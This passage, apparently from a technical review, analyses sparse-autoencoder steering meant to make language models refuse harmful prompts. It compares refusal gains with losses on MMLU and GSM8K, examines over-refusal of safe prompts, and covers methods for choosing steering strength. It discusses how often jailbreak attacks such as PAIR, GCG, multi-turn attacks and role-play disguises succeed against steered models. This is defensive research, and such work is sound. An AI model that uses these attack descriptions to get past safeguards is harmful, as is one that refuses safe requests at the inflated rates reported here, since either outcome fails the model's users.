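For each extra point in the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, the MMLU score fell about 13 times as much in the second step as in the first, and the GSM8K score fell about 17 times as much.

These ratios slightly understate the benefit of the higher clamp, because a model that already refuses 91% of unsafe prompts has little room to improve. Out of 1,000 unsafe prompts, the model would fail to refuse 417 without steering, 94 at a clamp of 10 and 40 at 12. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 removes more than half of the remaining failures, which could matter a great deal if each failure is serious.

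Whether that is worth it depends on how many users have harmful aims. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, raising the strength from 10 to 12 would make the model refuse about 5 more unsafe prompts and about 2,700 more safe ones. The 2,700 is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts use the same role-play and hypothetical framing as its unsafe ones. But it would have to be hundreds of times too high for the increase to be worth it in a general-purpose assistant.

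The raw MMLU scores also understate the damage, because guessing scores about 25%. The unsteered model scores 68.80%, or 43.8 points above chance. The steered model is 33.6 points above chance at a clamp of 10, but only 11.0 points above at 12. It therefore keeps 77% of its advantage over guessing at the lower clamp and 25% at the higher one, where its raw score of 35.98% is still roughly half the unsteered score. GSM8K scores don't need this correction because the model has to write out a number. On that benchmark, it kept 85% of its score at 10 and 43% at 12.

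TruthfulQA scores fell the least of the three tests, but this may be because they had less room to fall. In the examples that O'Brien and colleagues print, the model has to label a statement true or false. If guessing scores about 50% in that format, the unsteered model scored only 15 points above chance, and a clamp of 12 removed 11 of those points.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so these losses came from wrong answers.

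### Different attacks need different strengths

WildGuard contains only single prompts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested feature 22373 against attacks that develop over several turns and against PAIR, an automated method of generating jailbreaks. The trade-off for extra protection differed in each case.

| | No steering | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 | MMLU lost per point gained, up to 10 | MMLU lost per point gained, 10 to 12 |
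|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts not refused | 41.7% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| PAIR attacks that succeeded | 91.4% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 still cut PAIR's success rate by 31 percentage points. Low clamps did almost nothing against PAIR, which succeeded 87% of the time at 4 and 70% at 8. An engineer who chose the strength using WildGuard alone would probably stop at 10 or below and leave the model vulnerable to PAIR.

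The multi-turn results deserve less weight. The average success rate with what appears to be the same system prompt is 29% in the main comparison but 71% in the appendix on attention steering. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

### Two features at once

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped features 22373 and 20528 together. With both at 12, the model refused 98.81% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts, but also 90.26% of the safe ones. Its MMLU score fell to 25.97%, about the same as random guessing, and its GSM8K score fell to 8.34%.

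Clamping two features to 12 is also a larger push than clamping one, so this doesn't show that combining features is a bad idea. The decoder vectors in this SAE have length 1. If the two features' vectors are roughly perpendicular and both features would otherwise be inactive, the combined push has a length of √(12² + 12²), or about 17. A fair comparison would lower both clamps to about 8.5, so that the combined push matched a single clamp of 12. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that using the same clamp for both features may not be optimal.

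The same pair worked far better at low strength against GCG, another automated attack. The table shows success rates for attacks that O'Brien and colleagues prepared using Phi-3 Mini itself and for those they prepared using other models.

| Clamp on both features | GCG success, prepared on Phi-3 Mini | GCG success, prepared on other models | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75% | 25.90% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
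| 4 | 13.00% | 6.90% | 65.79% | 84.46% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 4.05% | 64.22% | 83.70% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 1.50% | 61.67% | 81.65% |

At a clamp of 4, the attack prepared on Phi-3 Mini succeeded three-quarters less often, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GCG works by suppressing refusal, and that keeping the refusal features moderately active is therefore enough to defeat it.

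This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report how many safe prompts the model refused with both features at these low clamps, or how many of WildGuard's unsafe prompts it refused. Even so, the result shows that refusal steering doesn't always greatly reduce a model's abilities.

### The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a new SAE at layer 6, to check that Phi-3 Mini was not a special case. Two features, 22992 and 28305, looked promising. The main text reports results for feature 28305 at a clamp of 2.5, but the table there contains a mistake that makes over-refusal look far worse than it was.

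That table gives 60.65% both for safe XSTest questions refused and for GSM8K accuracy. The full results in the appendix give 8.00% for the XSTest figure, the same as without steering, and 60.65% only for GSM8K. The GSM8K score was evidently copied into the wrong column. The corrected figures for feature 28305 are:

| Clamp | Unsafe refused, WildGuard | Safe refused, WildGuard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
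| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.0 | 67.51% | 5.40% | 66.84% | 83.93% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 63.38% | 76.57% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

The correction changes the interpretation of the replication. On Llama, moderate steering made the model refuse a fifth more of WildGuard's unsafe prompts with little over-refusal, so the main harm was to its capabilities.

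The GSM8K score fell suddenly as the clamp increased. It was slightly above the unsteered score at a clamp of 1.5, 18 points below it at 2.5, and almost zero at 3.0. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3.0 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 2.3 points but lowered GSM8K by 53.6 points. MMLU fell by only 6 points over the same step, so an engineer tracking MMLU alone would have missed the collapse in GSM8K.

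Accuracy on arithmetic problems may fall abruptly because a single mistake can spoil a chain of reasoning. If a solution takes eight steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve 85% of the problems, but at 88% per step it will solve only 36%. Errors don't multiply this way on a multiple-choice test where the model only has to name a letter.

Refusal rates alone can't reveal whether a model is broken. With feature 22992 clamped to 8, the model still appeared to refuse 87.67% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, but it scored only 1.66% on MMLU and 0.23% on GSM8K. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the model was either refusing the questions or no longer naming a valid answer.

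Raw clamp values can't be compared across models. Phi-3 Mini needed clamps of 10 or more on feature 22373 for strong effects, while Llama's GSM8K score had already collapsed by the time its clamp reached 3.

### Why the cost accelerates

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers an explanation for why weak steering does little harm to a model's capabilities. The paper analyses dense steering in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly, then tests the resulting predictions on eleven real models.

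In the simplified model, a steering vector shifts the score of each possible next token t by an amount Mₜ, which is high for tokens associated with the target concept. With steering strength α, a token that had probability pₜ gets a new probability proportional to pₜ exp(αMₜ). The average increase in prediction loss for a given context is then

log(Σ pₜ exp(αMₜ)) − α Σ pₜMₜ ≈ ½ α² Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of the shifts, weighted by the original probabilities. The terms proportional to α cancel because the unsteered model already predicts as well as it can, so a very small change in either direction does almost no harm. What remains grows with the square of α.

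As steering gets stronger, the benefit grows more slowly than the loss. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and steering shifts their scores by +α and −α. At α = 0.1, the favoured token's probability rises by 5.0 points and the loss rises by 0.005. At α = 0.2, the probability rises by 9.9 points, about twice as much, and the loss rises by 0.020, four times as much.

The benefit levels off at higher strengths because a probability can't exceed 100%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the probability that the target concept appears in the output mostly follows an S-shaped curve. The loss eventually levels off too, but only once the steering vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

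Their theory covers prediction loss under dense steering, and they leave SAEs to future work. Still, clamping an inactive feature adds a fixed vector, as dense steering does, and some of O'Brien and colleagues' MMLU results fit the same quadratic pattern. With two features clamped to 4, 5 and 6 on Phi-3 Mini, the MMLU loss divided by the square of the clamp is 0.19, 0.18 and 0.20. As the clamp on Llama's feature 28305 rises from 0.5 to 4, the loss grows from 0.4 to 28 points, but the ratio stays between 1.1 and 1.7.

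The pattern doesn't always hold. With feature 22373 alone on Phi-3 Mini, the ratio more than doubles between strengths 10 and 12, and GSM8K scores don't follow the pattern at all. A square law can help an engineer guess the loss in capability from a small increase in strength, but it can't predict a sudden drop.

### Later results on Qwen and Gemma

He, Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure with their SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They took candidate features from a single written refusal, chose one for each model, and added a multiple of its decoder vector at every token except the first. They identified refusals by stock phrases, as Galichin and colleagues did.

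| | Qwen3-1.7B, no steering | Qwen3-1.7B, steered | Qwen3-4B, no steering | Qwen3-4B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe refused, WildGuard | 26.3% | 40.1% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| Safe refused, WildGuard | 4.3% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Unsafe refused, XSTest | 59.5% | 76.0% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| Safe refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 51.6% |

In the smaller model, refusals of unsafe prompts rose more than refusals of safe ones on XSTest, but on WildGuard both rose by 14 points. In the larger model, refusals of safe prompts rose more than refusals of unsafe ones on both collections.

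As He, Wang and colleagues increased the strength, refusals of unsafe prompts rose, peaked at a multiplier of about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell almost to zero. They attribute the fall to steering so strong that it disrupts the model's internal representations. In theoretical work, Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict a similar pattern for individual tokens. As strength increases, they expect most tokens related to the target concept to become more likely, peak, and then give way to a few dominant ones. The words that begin an apology could easily be among those that become less likely after the peak.

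On Llama, refusals never collapsed in this way, even at strengths that destroyed the model's other abilities. Scoring may explain part of the difference. A keyword test counts a reply with no apology as compliance, even if the reply is gibberish, while the WildGuard classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used could have counted some damaged replies as refusals.

He, Wang and colleagues didn't test the steered models' capabilities, so we don't know how much steering at their chosen strengths reduced them. One of their controls suggests the loss could be substantial. Steering with a random feature cut Qwen3-4B's refusals on a mixed set of harmful requests from 76% to about 1%. If a random feature can do that, the strength they used may already be high enough to disrupt the model in other ways.

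*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) reports much smaller losses. The paper mainly tests a new SAE design, but it also covers clamping features in two ordinary kinds of SAE, each at two layers per model. Safety was measured on HarmBench, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

| Ordinary SAEs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, no steering | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| HarmBench, steered | 77.0 to 79.1 | 69.5 to 70.2 |
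| MMLU, no steering | 77.3 | 52.2 |
| MMLU, steered | 75.0 to 75.7 | 48.2 to 49.1 |
| Share of MMLU score above chance lost | 3 to 4% | 11 to 15% |

Qwen3-4B lost about 2 points on MMLU for a 60-point gain in safety. Per point of safety gained, that is roughly a tenth of the loss that O'Brien and colleagues found on Phi-3 Mini at a clamp of 10. Gemma's MMLU losses were also small in raw points, but they look larger relative to its margin above chance because its score was low to begin with.

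It's hard to tell why steering lowered capability scores so much less here. Zhu and colleagues used different models, steered in the middle layers and tested on different prompts. They also report only one result for each SAE and layer, without giving the clamp values or showing what happens at other strengths. They didn't test over-refusal or arithmetic, and on Llama a clamp of 2.5 lowered GSM8K by twice as many points as MMLU. Their results are good evidence that large safety gains can leave MMLU scores almost unchanged, but weaker evidence that the models kept their other abilities.

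### Choosing a strength

An engineer who looks at the results before deciding how much damage to accept can justify almost any setting. It's better to fix the tolerable loss first. Assogba and colleagues do this with an explicit rule when they compare jailbreak defences: among all the settings tested, choose the one with the highest safety score for which

score without steering − score with steering ≤ v, on every capability test

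They repeat the choice for limits v from 0.05 to 1.0, on the same 0-to-1 scale as each test. This gives a best setting for each limit instead of a single result.

The table below applies the rule to O'Brien and colleagues' Llama results for both features at every published clamp. It uses MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K as the capability tests and refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts as the safety score.

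| Largest loss allowed on any test | Best setting | Unsafe refused | Safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Feature 28305 at 1.0 | 67.51% | 5.40% |
| 5 points | Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% |
| 10 points | Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% |
| 20 points | Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% |

With a limit of 5 points, the rule gives a clamp of 2.0 instead of the 2.5 in the paper's main text. Compared with 2.5, the lower clamp reduces refusals of unsafe prompts by 3.4 points, but scores 4.3 points higher on MMLU and 15.9 higher on GSM8K. Doubling the limit to 10 points doesn't change the result, because the next clamp tested exceeds that limit on GSM8K.

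The limit has to apply to each test separately, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them. At a clamp of 2.5, the average loss over the three tests is about 10 points, but the loss on GSM8K is 18. The choice of tests also matters because some abilities decline more than others. In Assogba and colleagues' experiments, scores on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell steadily as safety rose, while MMLU scores often barely changed. A sensible set would test knowledge, multi-step reasoning and instruction following, with a separate limit on refusals of safe prompts.

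Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend narrowing the search before applying such a limit. The engineer first raises the strength until the output clearly degenerates, for example by repeating a few tokens or ignoring the prompt, and discards everything above that point. The remaining range needs a fairly fine sweep, since Llama's GSM8K score fell from 77% to 7% between clamps of 2 and 3. An engineer steering several features also needs to sweep the number of features. Assogba and colleagues found that safety and capability changed fairly smoothly across both settings, which makes the search easier.

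The prompts used to choose the strength should not also be used to report the result. He, Wang and colleagues chose their multipliers from curves measured on the same three collections as their main results, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their 250 selection prompts from WildGuard's test set. The effects are too large for this to explain, but it could easily make one setting look a few points better than its neighbour.

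A published result should include refusals of safe and unsafe prompts and every capability score at each strength tested, starting with the unsteered model. Readers can then apply their own limit. They can also compare two methods at the same level of refusal, which isn't possible when each paper reports a single strength in its own units.

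## Finding the source of the damage

Lowering the steering strength limits the damage but doesn't explain it, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Control experiments by O'Brien and colleagues make it unlikely that the damage comes from the steered model refusing exam questions, which would call for a more selective refusal feature, or from the SAE garbling the activations, which would call for a better SAE. The rest of the evidence suggests that the damage comes from the steering itself, which changes the activations by a large amount and disturbs far more of the model's computation in some directions than in others. Making a model resist jailbreaks may also separately make it worse at following instructions.

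### Wrong answers, not refusals

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers of Phi-3 Mini when it was steered towards refusal, so its scores did not fall because it declined to answer. Scores also fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and not only in subjects that might plausibly trigger a refusal, such as grim historical events. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, three-quarters of them occupied, and the model has to work out how many are empty. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270, which is more than the building's total of 120 units.

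There was one clear pattern in the MMLU errors. The correct answers fall about equally on A, B, C and D, but the steered model chose C far more often than any other letter. It may therefore have kept much of its knowledge and lost marks to a habit of answering C. Suppose it answers C regardless on a share q of the questions, and answers the rest as well as it would without steering:

score = 25q + 68.8(1 − q)

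The score of 35.98% at a clamp of 12 gives q ≈ 0.75, and the score of 58.62% at a clamp of 10 gives q ≈ 0.23. If this were the whole explanation, the model at a clamp of 12 would correctly answer about 92% of the questions whose answer is C and only 17% of the others. O'Brien and colleagues don't break the scores down by correct letter, but doing so would need no new runs.

A bias towards one letter can't explain the losses on GSM8K, where the model has to write a number and its score fell by more than half. The bias may be a symptom of the damage. A model that can no longer work out the answer still produces a letter, and the steering vector may happen to push the model towards C.

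### The autoencoder's reconstruction

To test whether the SAE was doing the harm, O'Brien and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini on the SAE's reconstruction without clamping anything.

| | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| Reconstruction, no steering | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |

MMLU fell by 2.3 points and the other two scores rose slightly. Even if all 2.3 points carried over to the steered model, they would account for only 23% of its MMLU loss at a clamp of 10 and 7% at a clamp of 12.

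The SAE's reconstruction errors probably didn't carry over to the steering experiments. There, O'Brien and colleagues added the error term back, so steering was the only change to the activations. If they had also added it back in this control, the model would have been unchanged and the scores should have been identical. The scores differed slightly, which suggests that they left it out. That would make the control a harsher test of the SAE than the steering runs were.

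This result rules out only one SAE at one layer as the source of the damage. Anyone who discards the error term or runs a base model's SAE on a chat model should repeat the control, because a poorer reconstruction could seriously harm capability in those cases.

### Is refusal tied to general ability?

One experiment by O'Brien and colleagues casts doubt on the suggestion in their abstract that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled" with general capabilities than researchers had thought. They steered feature 216, which was also active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but seemed to concern Western philosophy.

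With this feature amplified, Phi-3 Mini still correctly located the United Nations headquarters. But when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, it brought up Kant's idea of the noumenal self. It also credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores sometimes fell even further than with the refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering rather than a clear tradeoff between safety and ability.

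Steering with features that researchers had associated with reasoning can do similar damage. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B with the three features that best separated reasoning text from other text. They tested the steered model on AIME, which contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

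| Feature steered | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The drop from 37.9% to 13.6% is too large to call minimal, which is how the abstract describes these changes. The lower score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The AIME results are much less certain because the percentages fit a set of 30 problems, which would make the largest drop only five problems.

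In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of the features that appeared to represent reasoning. Amplifying one may simply push the model towards stock phrases, so their result does not show that they disrupted the model's reasoning. This makes it more like the philosophy result, since both features lowered scores on tasks unrelated to safety.

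Steering a feature that isn't about refusal can also damage refusal. Clamping the philosophy feature at 12 lowered refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 30%, so the model hardly distinguished between them. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that dense steering towards traits not explicitly tied to refusal can weaken refusal too, especially when the vector points away from the refusal direction.

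These experiments show that steering can damage a model even when it doesn't use a safety feature. Refusal features might still do more damage than others, and ruling that out would require comparing them with many unrelated features at the same strength. O'Brien and colleagues ran the benchmarks on only one unrelated feature, which was about philosophy and was chosen because that subject has no obvious connection to safety.

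The evidence for a link between safety and instruction following is better. In Assogba and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, IFEval scores fell almost in a straight line as safety rose. The table shows, for three of their models, the safest setting that lowered no capability score by more than 10 points.

| Change, in points | Safety gained | IFEval lost | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.4 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
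| Gemma 2 9B | 14.3 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In all three models, only the IFEval score came close to the limit. One plausible reason is that many jailbreaks are themselves instructions, such as to play a character or to begin the reply with a title. A model that follows such instructions less often will resist more jailbreaks but also fail more of IFEval's checks.

One of Assogba and colleagues' comparison methods supports this reading, because it reduced instruction following without any steering vector. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model to behave safely when its activations are disturbed, raised Gemma 2 2B's safety score from 53.9 to 91.3. Its IFEval score fell from 65.7 to 44.6, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. But the fine-tuning could have damaged instruction following for reasons unrelated to the safety gain. Higher safety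 also doesn't always come with worse instruction following, since a short safety reminder in the prompt raised safety by 6 to 10 points in the same three models and left IFEval almost unchanged.

There may be a real tradeoff between resisting jailbreaks and following instructions, but it doesn't explain why Phi-3 Mini lost so much knowledge and arithmetic ability. The MMLU scores in Assogba and colleagues' experiments show that a model can become safer without losing much of what it knows.

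### Pushing activations outside their normal range

Clamping a feature moves the activation by (c − zᵢ)dᵢ. The decoder vectors in O'Brien and colleagues' SAE have length 1, so clamping an inactive feature to 12 moves the activation 12 units in one direction at every token. The later layers never received such activations in training and may process them badly.

O'Brien and colleagues don't list the natural activations of feature 22373, their main refusal feature, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. In that experiment, they multiplied the feature's existing value by a fixed factor instead of clamping it.

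| Multiplier | Safe XSTest questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 100 | 32.8% | 67.73% | 82.41% |
| 250 | 55.6% | 43.70% | 43.70% |
| 500 | 74.0% | 1.80% | 31.08% |
| 1,000 | 73.2% | 0.26% | 18.80% |

The two identical scores at a multiplier of 250 look like a copying error, but 43.70% falls between the scores at clamps of 10 and 12 on either test. If multiplying by 250 does about as much harm as clamping to 11, the feature's typical value on benchmark questions is about 11/250, or 0.04. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the value varies from token to token, but it suggests that the clamp raised the feature to hundreds of times its usual value on these questions. The gap would be smaller during refusals, when the feature is naturally more active.

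Templeton and colleagues also had to set features beyond their natural activation range. Ma and colleagues added twice the highest activation each feature had reached on reasoning text.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) and *Why Steering Works* (2026) both attribute the failure of strong steering to activations that drift too far from what the model normally produces, though neither statement is a test of this explanation. *Why Steering Works* treats normal activations as lying near a surface, or manifold, and assumes that later layers become less reliable as an activation moves away from it. *ScopeSAE* gives the same explanation when describing a limitation of its own method.

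Activations that no prompt could produce can't be harmful in themselves. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely produces such activations. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of activations, and almost any shift, however small, misses all of them. Yet clamping two refusal features to 4 left Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K score slightly above its unsteered level. If steering causes damage by moving activations away from natural ones, the damage must depend on how far they move and in which direction.

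*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers a more direct test. It used simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, to compare ordinary steering, which moves activations in a straight line, with steering along a curved surface fitted to the model's natural activations. The curved route gave outputs more like the model's normal ones. This is good evidence that the route matters for concepts with a simple, known arrangement, such as the days of the week. Nobody has shown that refusal has such an arrangement, and the test measured how natural the outputs were, not how much ability the model lost.

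Large steering scales damage capability whether or not the vectors are built with SAEs. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) compared both kinds of vector on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro. With every method, performance fell little at scales below about 50, dropped sharply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Since vectors built without SAEs also caused this damage, SAE features are probably not its source.

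But the size of the change can't fully explain the damage, as O'Brien and colleagues' second refusal feature shows. Clamping feature 20528 to 12 changes the model's activations about as much as clamping feature 22373 to 12, because both decoder vectors have length 1 and both features are normally close to zero on benchmark text.

| Feature clamped to 12 | MMLU points lost | GSM8K points lost |
|---|---|---|
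| 22373 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| 20528 | 11.3 | 5.6 |

Pushing the activations by the same distance reduced arithmetic performance about eight times as much in one direction as in the other. Control experiments in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also indicate that the effects of dense steering depend on the learned direction and not on generic disturbance of the activations.

The kind of damage varies too. Phi-3 Mini stayed broadly coherent while its MMLU score collapsed. At the strongest setting that Assogba and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's replies to harmful requests fell to the bottom of the fluency scale, but it still scored 64.4% on MMLU, against 68.2% without steering. This suggests that strong steering doesn't simply break the later layers, since that should have damaged both abilities together.

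Taimeskhanov and colleagues approximate the loss as ½α²Var(M), which depends on both the length of the steering vector and how unevenly it shifts the scores of possible next tokens. Two vectors of the same length can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether statistics that take little compute could show which features are risky to steer with, before an engineer runs a full set of benchmarks on each one. The study covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

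For each feature, Duan added the decoder vector at a strength of 1 to the last token of various passages from Wikipedia, and measured two things. Stability is how consistently the push changes the model's output scores from one passage to another. Collateral spread is how many other features, usually at a later layer, change by more than a small threshold. For a small push, the change in another feature j is approximately

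Δuⱼ ≈ α gⱼ · d

where gⱼ describes how sensitive that feature is to movement in each direction. A decoder vector d that overlaps with many of these sensitive directions will disturb many features at once.

Calculating every gⱼ would take a lot of compute, so Duan substituted simpler statistics, such as how close the decoder vector is to its neighbours, how often the feature activates alongside others, and how strongly its direction affects the output scores without passing through later layers. A regression then used these statistics to predict the side effects of features it had not been fitted on. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It also shows how, on new text, the features predicted to be cleanest compared with those predicted to be messiest.

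| Model | Correlation, stability | Correlation, collateral spread | Features predicted to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, less spread |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less spread only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less spread only |

In Llama, features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral spread for the same size of effect. In Gemma, the difference was only 4%, and a second measure of stability, which ignores whether the effect reverses direction, was almost unpredictable. Crowding among decoder vectors was the most useful statistic in GPT-2, while the direct effect on output scores best predicted collateral spread in Pythia and Llama. Engineers moving to a new model would therefore have to steer a sample of its features, measure their side effects and refit the predictor.

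Duan's results don't show that O'Brien and colleagues could have used the method to foresee the problem with feature 22373. Collateral spread counts changes in other features, some of which may be harmless, and Duan didn't test knowledge or reasoning. Steering strength also limits the method. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean remained more stable, but their advantage in collateral spread faded. Refusal steering often pushes hard enough that the approximation above no longer holds. Benchmarks can also miss damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that steering within a set limit on the tests it protected could still harm abilities that those tests didn't cover.

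Khan and colleagues instead predicted the smallest strength that a feature needs to increase refusal. They tried two statistics computed from the decoder vectors alone and a third, based on how features activate together on a set of prompts, that proved unreliable. The main statistic, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its 50 nearest neighbours. Features with higher neighbour density generally needed less strength.

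| Model and layer | Correlation between neighbour density and strength needed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | −0.13, not significant |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | About 0 |

These figures leave out features that never reached the target. Khan and colleagues used the decoder geometry to sort features into easy and hard to steer, and it ranked an easy feature above a hard one 61% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer. It predicted the actual steering strength poorly, so it could shorten a search but not replace one. It also failed near the end of the network. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the activations were much larger, and Khan and colleagues estimate that the same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly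 as at layer 22. The output became incoherent too often for a reliable result.

The proposed explanation for the correlation is that steering one feature also moves the model along the directions of neighbouring features. If two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 4 along the other. This helps when the neighbours also promote refusal. One analysis measured how closely features' neighbours aligned with an average of the selected features' directions. The alignment was 3.4 times as high for features that were easy to steer as for those that were hard to steer.

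The same overlap could increase the damage. Duan found that features with crowded decoder vectors had more collateral spread in GPT-2, while in most of Khan and colleagues' tests, crowded features needed less steering strength. A crowded feature might therefore disturb more of the model at a given strength but need less strength to produce a refusal. Neither study shows which effect is larger, and Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

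An experiment to settle this would compare features at the same refusal rate instead of the same strength. Researchers would strengthen crowded and isolated refusal features until each made the model refuse, say, 80% of unsafe prompts, then measure knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and refusals of safe prompts. Adding unrelated features and random directions at the same lengths would show how much of the loss comes from the length of the added vector alone. If the refusal features still did more damage than these controls, there would be much stronger evidence that refusal is entangled with general ability.

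## Reducing the cost: better selection, gating and lighter intervention

Steering seems to do most of its damage by pushing activations far in directions that the later layers are sensitive to. An engineer can look for a less damaging push, or apply the same push to fewer prompts or tokens. Either approach can restore a benchmark score, but only a less damaging push helps a user whose harmless prompt still gets steered.

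### Choosing features by what a disguise changes

Ranking features by how active they are on harmful requests can favour features that merely respond to harmful subjects. Assogba and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping the subject fixed. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), compares the same harmful request with and without a disguise, such as a role-play scenario, and looks for the features that the disguise changes. It has five steps:

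1. Place each harmful request, word for word, inside a disguise. The training set has 2,020 such pairs, made from 404 requests and five disguises.
2. Run both versions through the chat model and encode the activations with the SAE. Average each feature over the words of the request, leaving out the words of the disguise, and take the difference: δᵢ = mean(zᵢ on the request alone) − mean(zᵢ on the same words in disguise).
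3. Discard any feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs, since such a common change probably reflects formatting. Check that each remaining feature changes in a consistent direction, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. Correct for the tens of thousands of tests, so that only about 5% of the features that pass should be flukes.
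4. Rank the features that pass by the size of their median difference divided by its standard deviation.
5. Shift the top n features by their average difference times a strength α. This adds the same vector, α Σ δ̄ᵢdᵢ, at every token except the special tokens.

The ranking in step 4 favours small, steady changes over large, erratic ones. Suppose one feature changes by 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 across five pairs, and another by 0, 1, 3, 10 and 16. The second has the larger average change (6 versus 2.4), but the first has the higher score (about 4 versus 0.5), so CC-Delta picks the first feature before the second.

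On Llama 3.1 8B, the disguises lowered the activity of all 25 top-ranked features, and only six were active in the disguised prompts. Steering therefore mostly restores activity that the disguise removed. This is hard to tell from the features' automatic labels. One is about freedom of speech, but others are about musicians and health-conscious drinks. An engineer who searched by label would probably have missed these features, and would find it hard to explain to an auditor why they make the model safer.

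Assogba and colleagues set n and α with their loss-limit rule. At a limit of 10 points, Qwen2.5 7B had the largest safety gain of the four chat models. Its safety score rose from 53.3 to 70.4, while it lost 0.6 points on MMLU and 7.4 on IFEval. The other three gained 6.5 to 14.3 points in safety and, like Qwen, lost much more on IFEval than on MMLU.

These gains are modest, and larger ones reduce capability much more. The table shows safety scores against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a disguised request based on the model's replies. The limits apply to MMLU, IFEval and the fluency of the model's replies to undisguised harmful requests.

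| Safety against PAIR | No steering | 10-point limit | 25-point limit | 50-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 92.9 |
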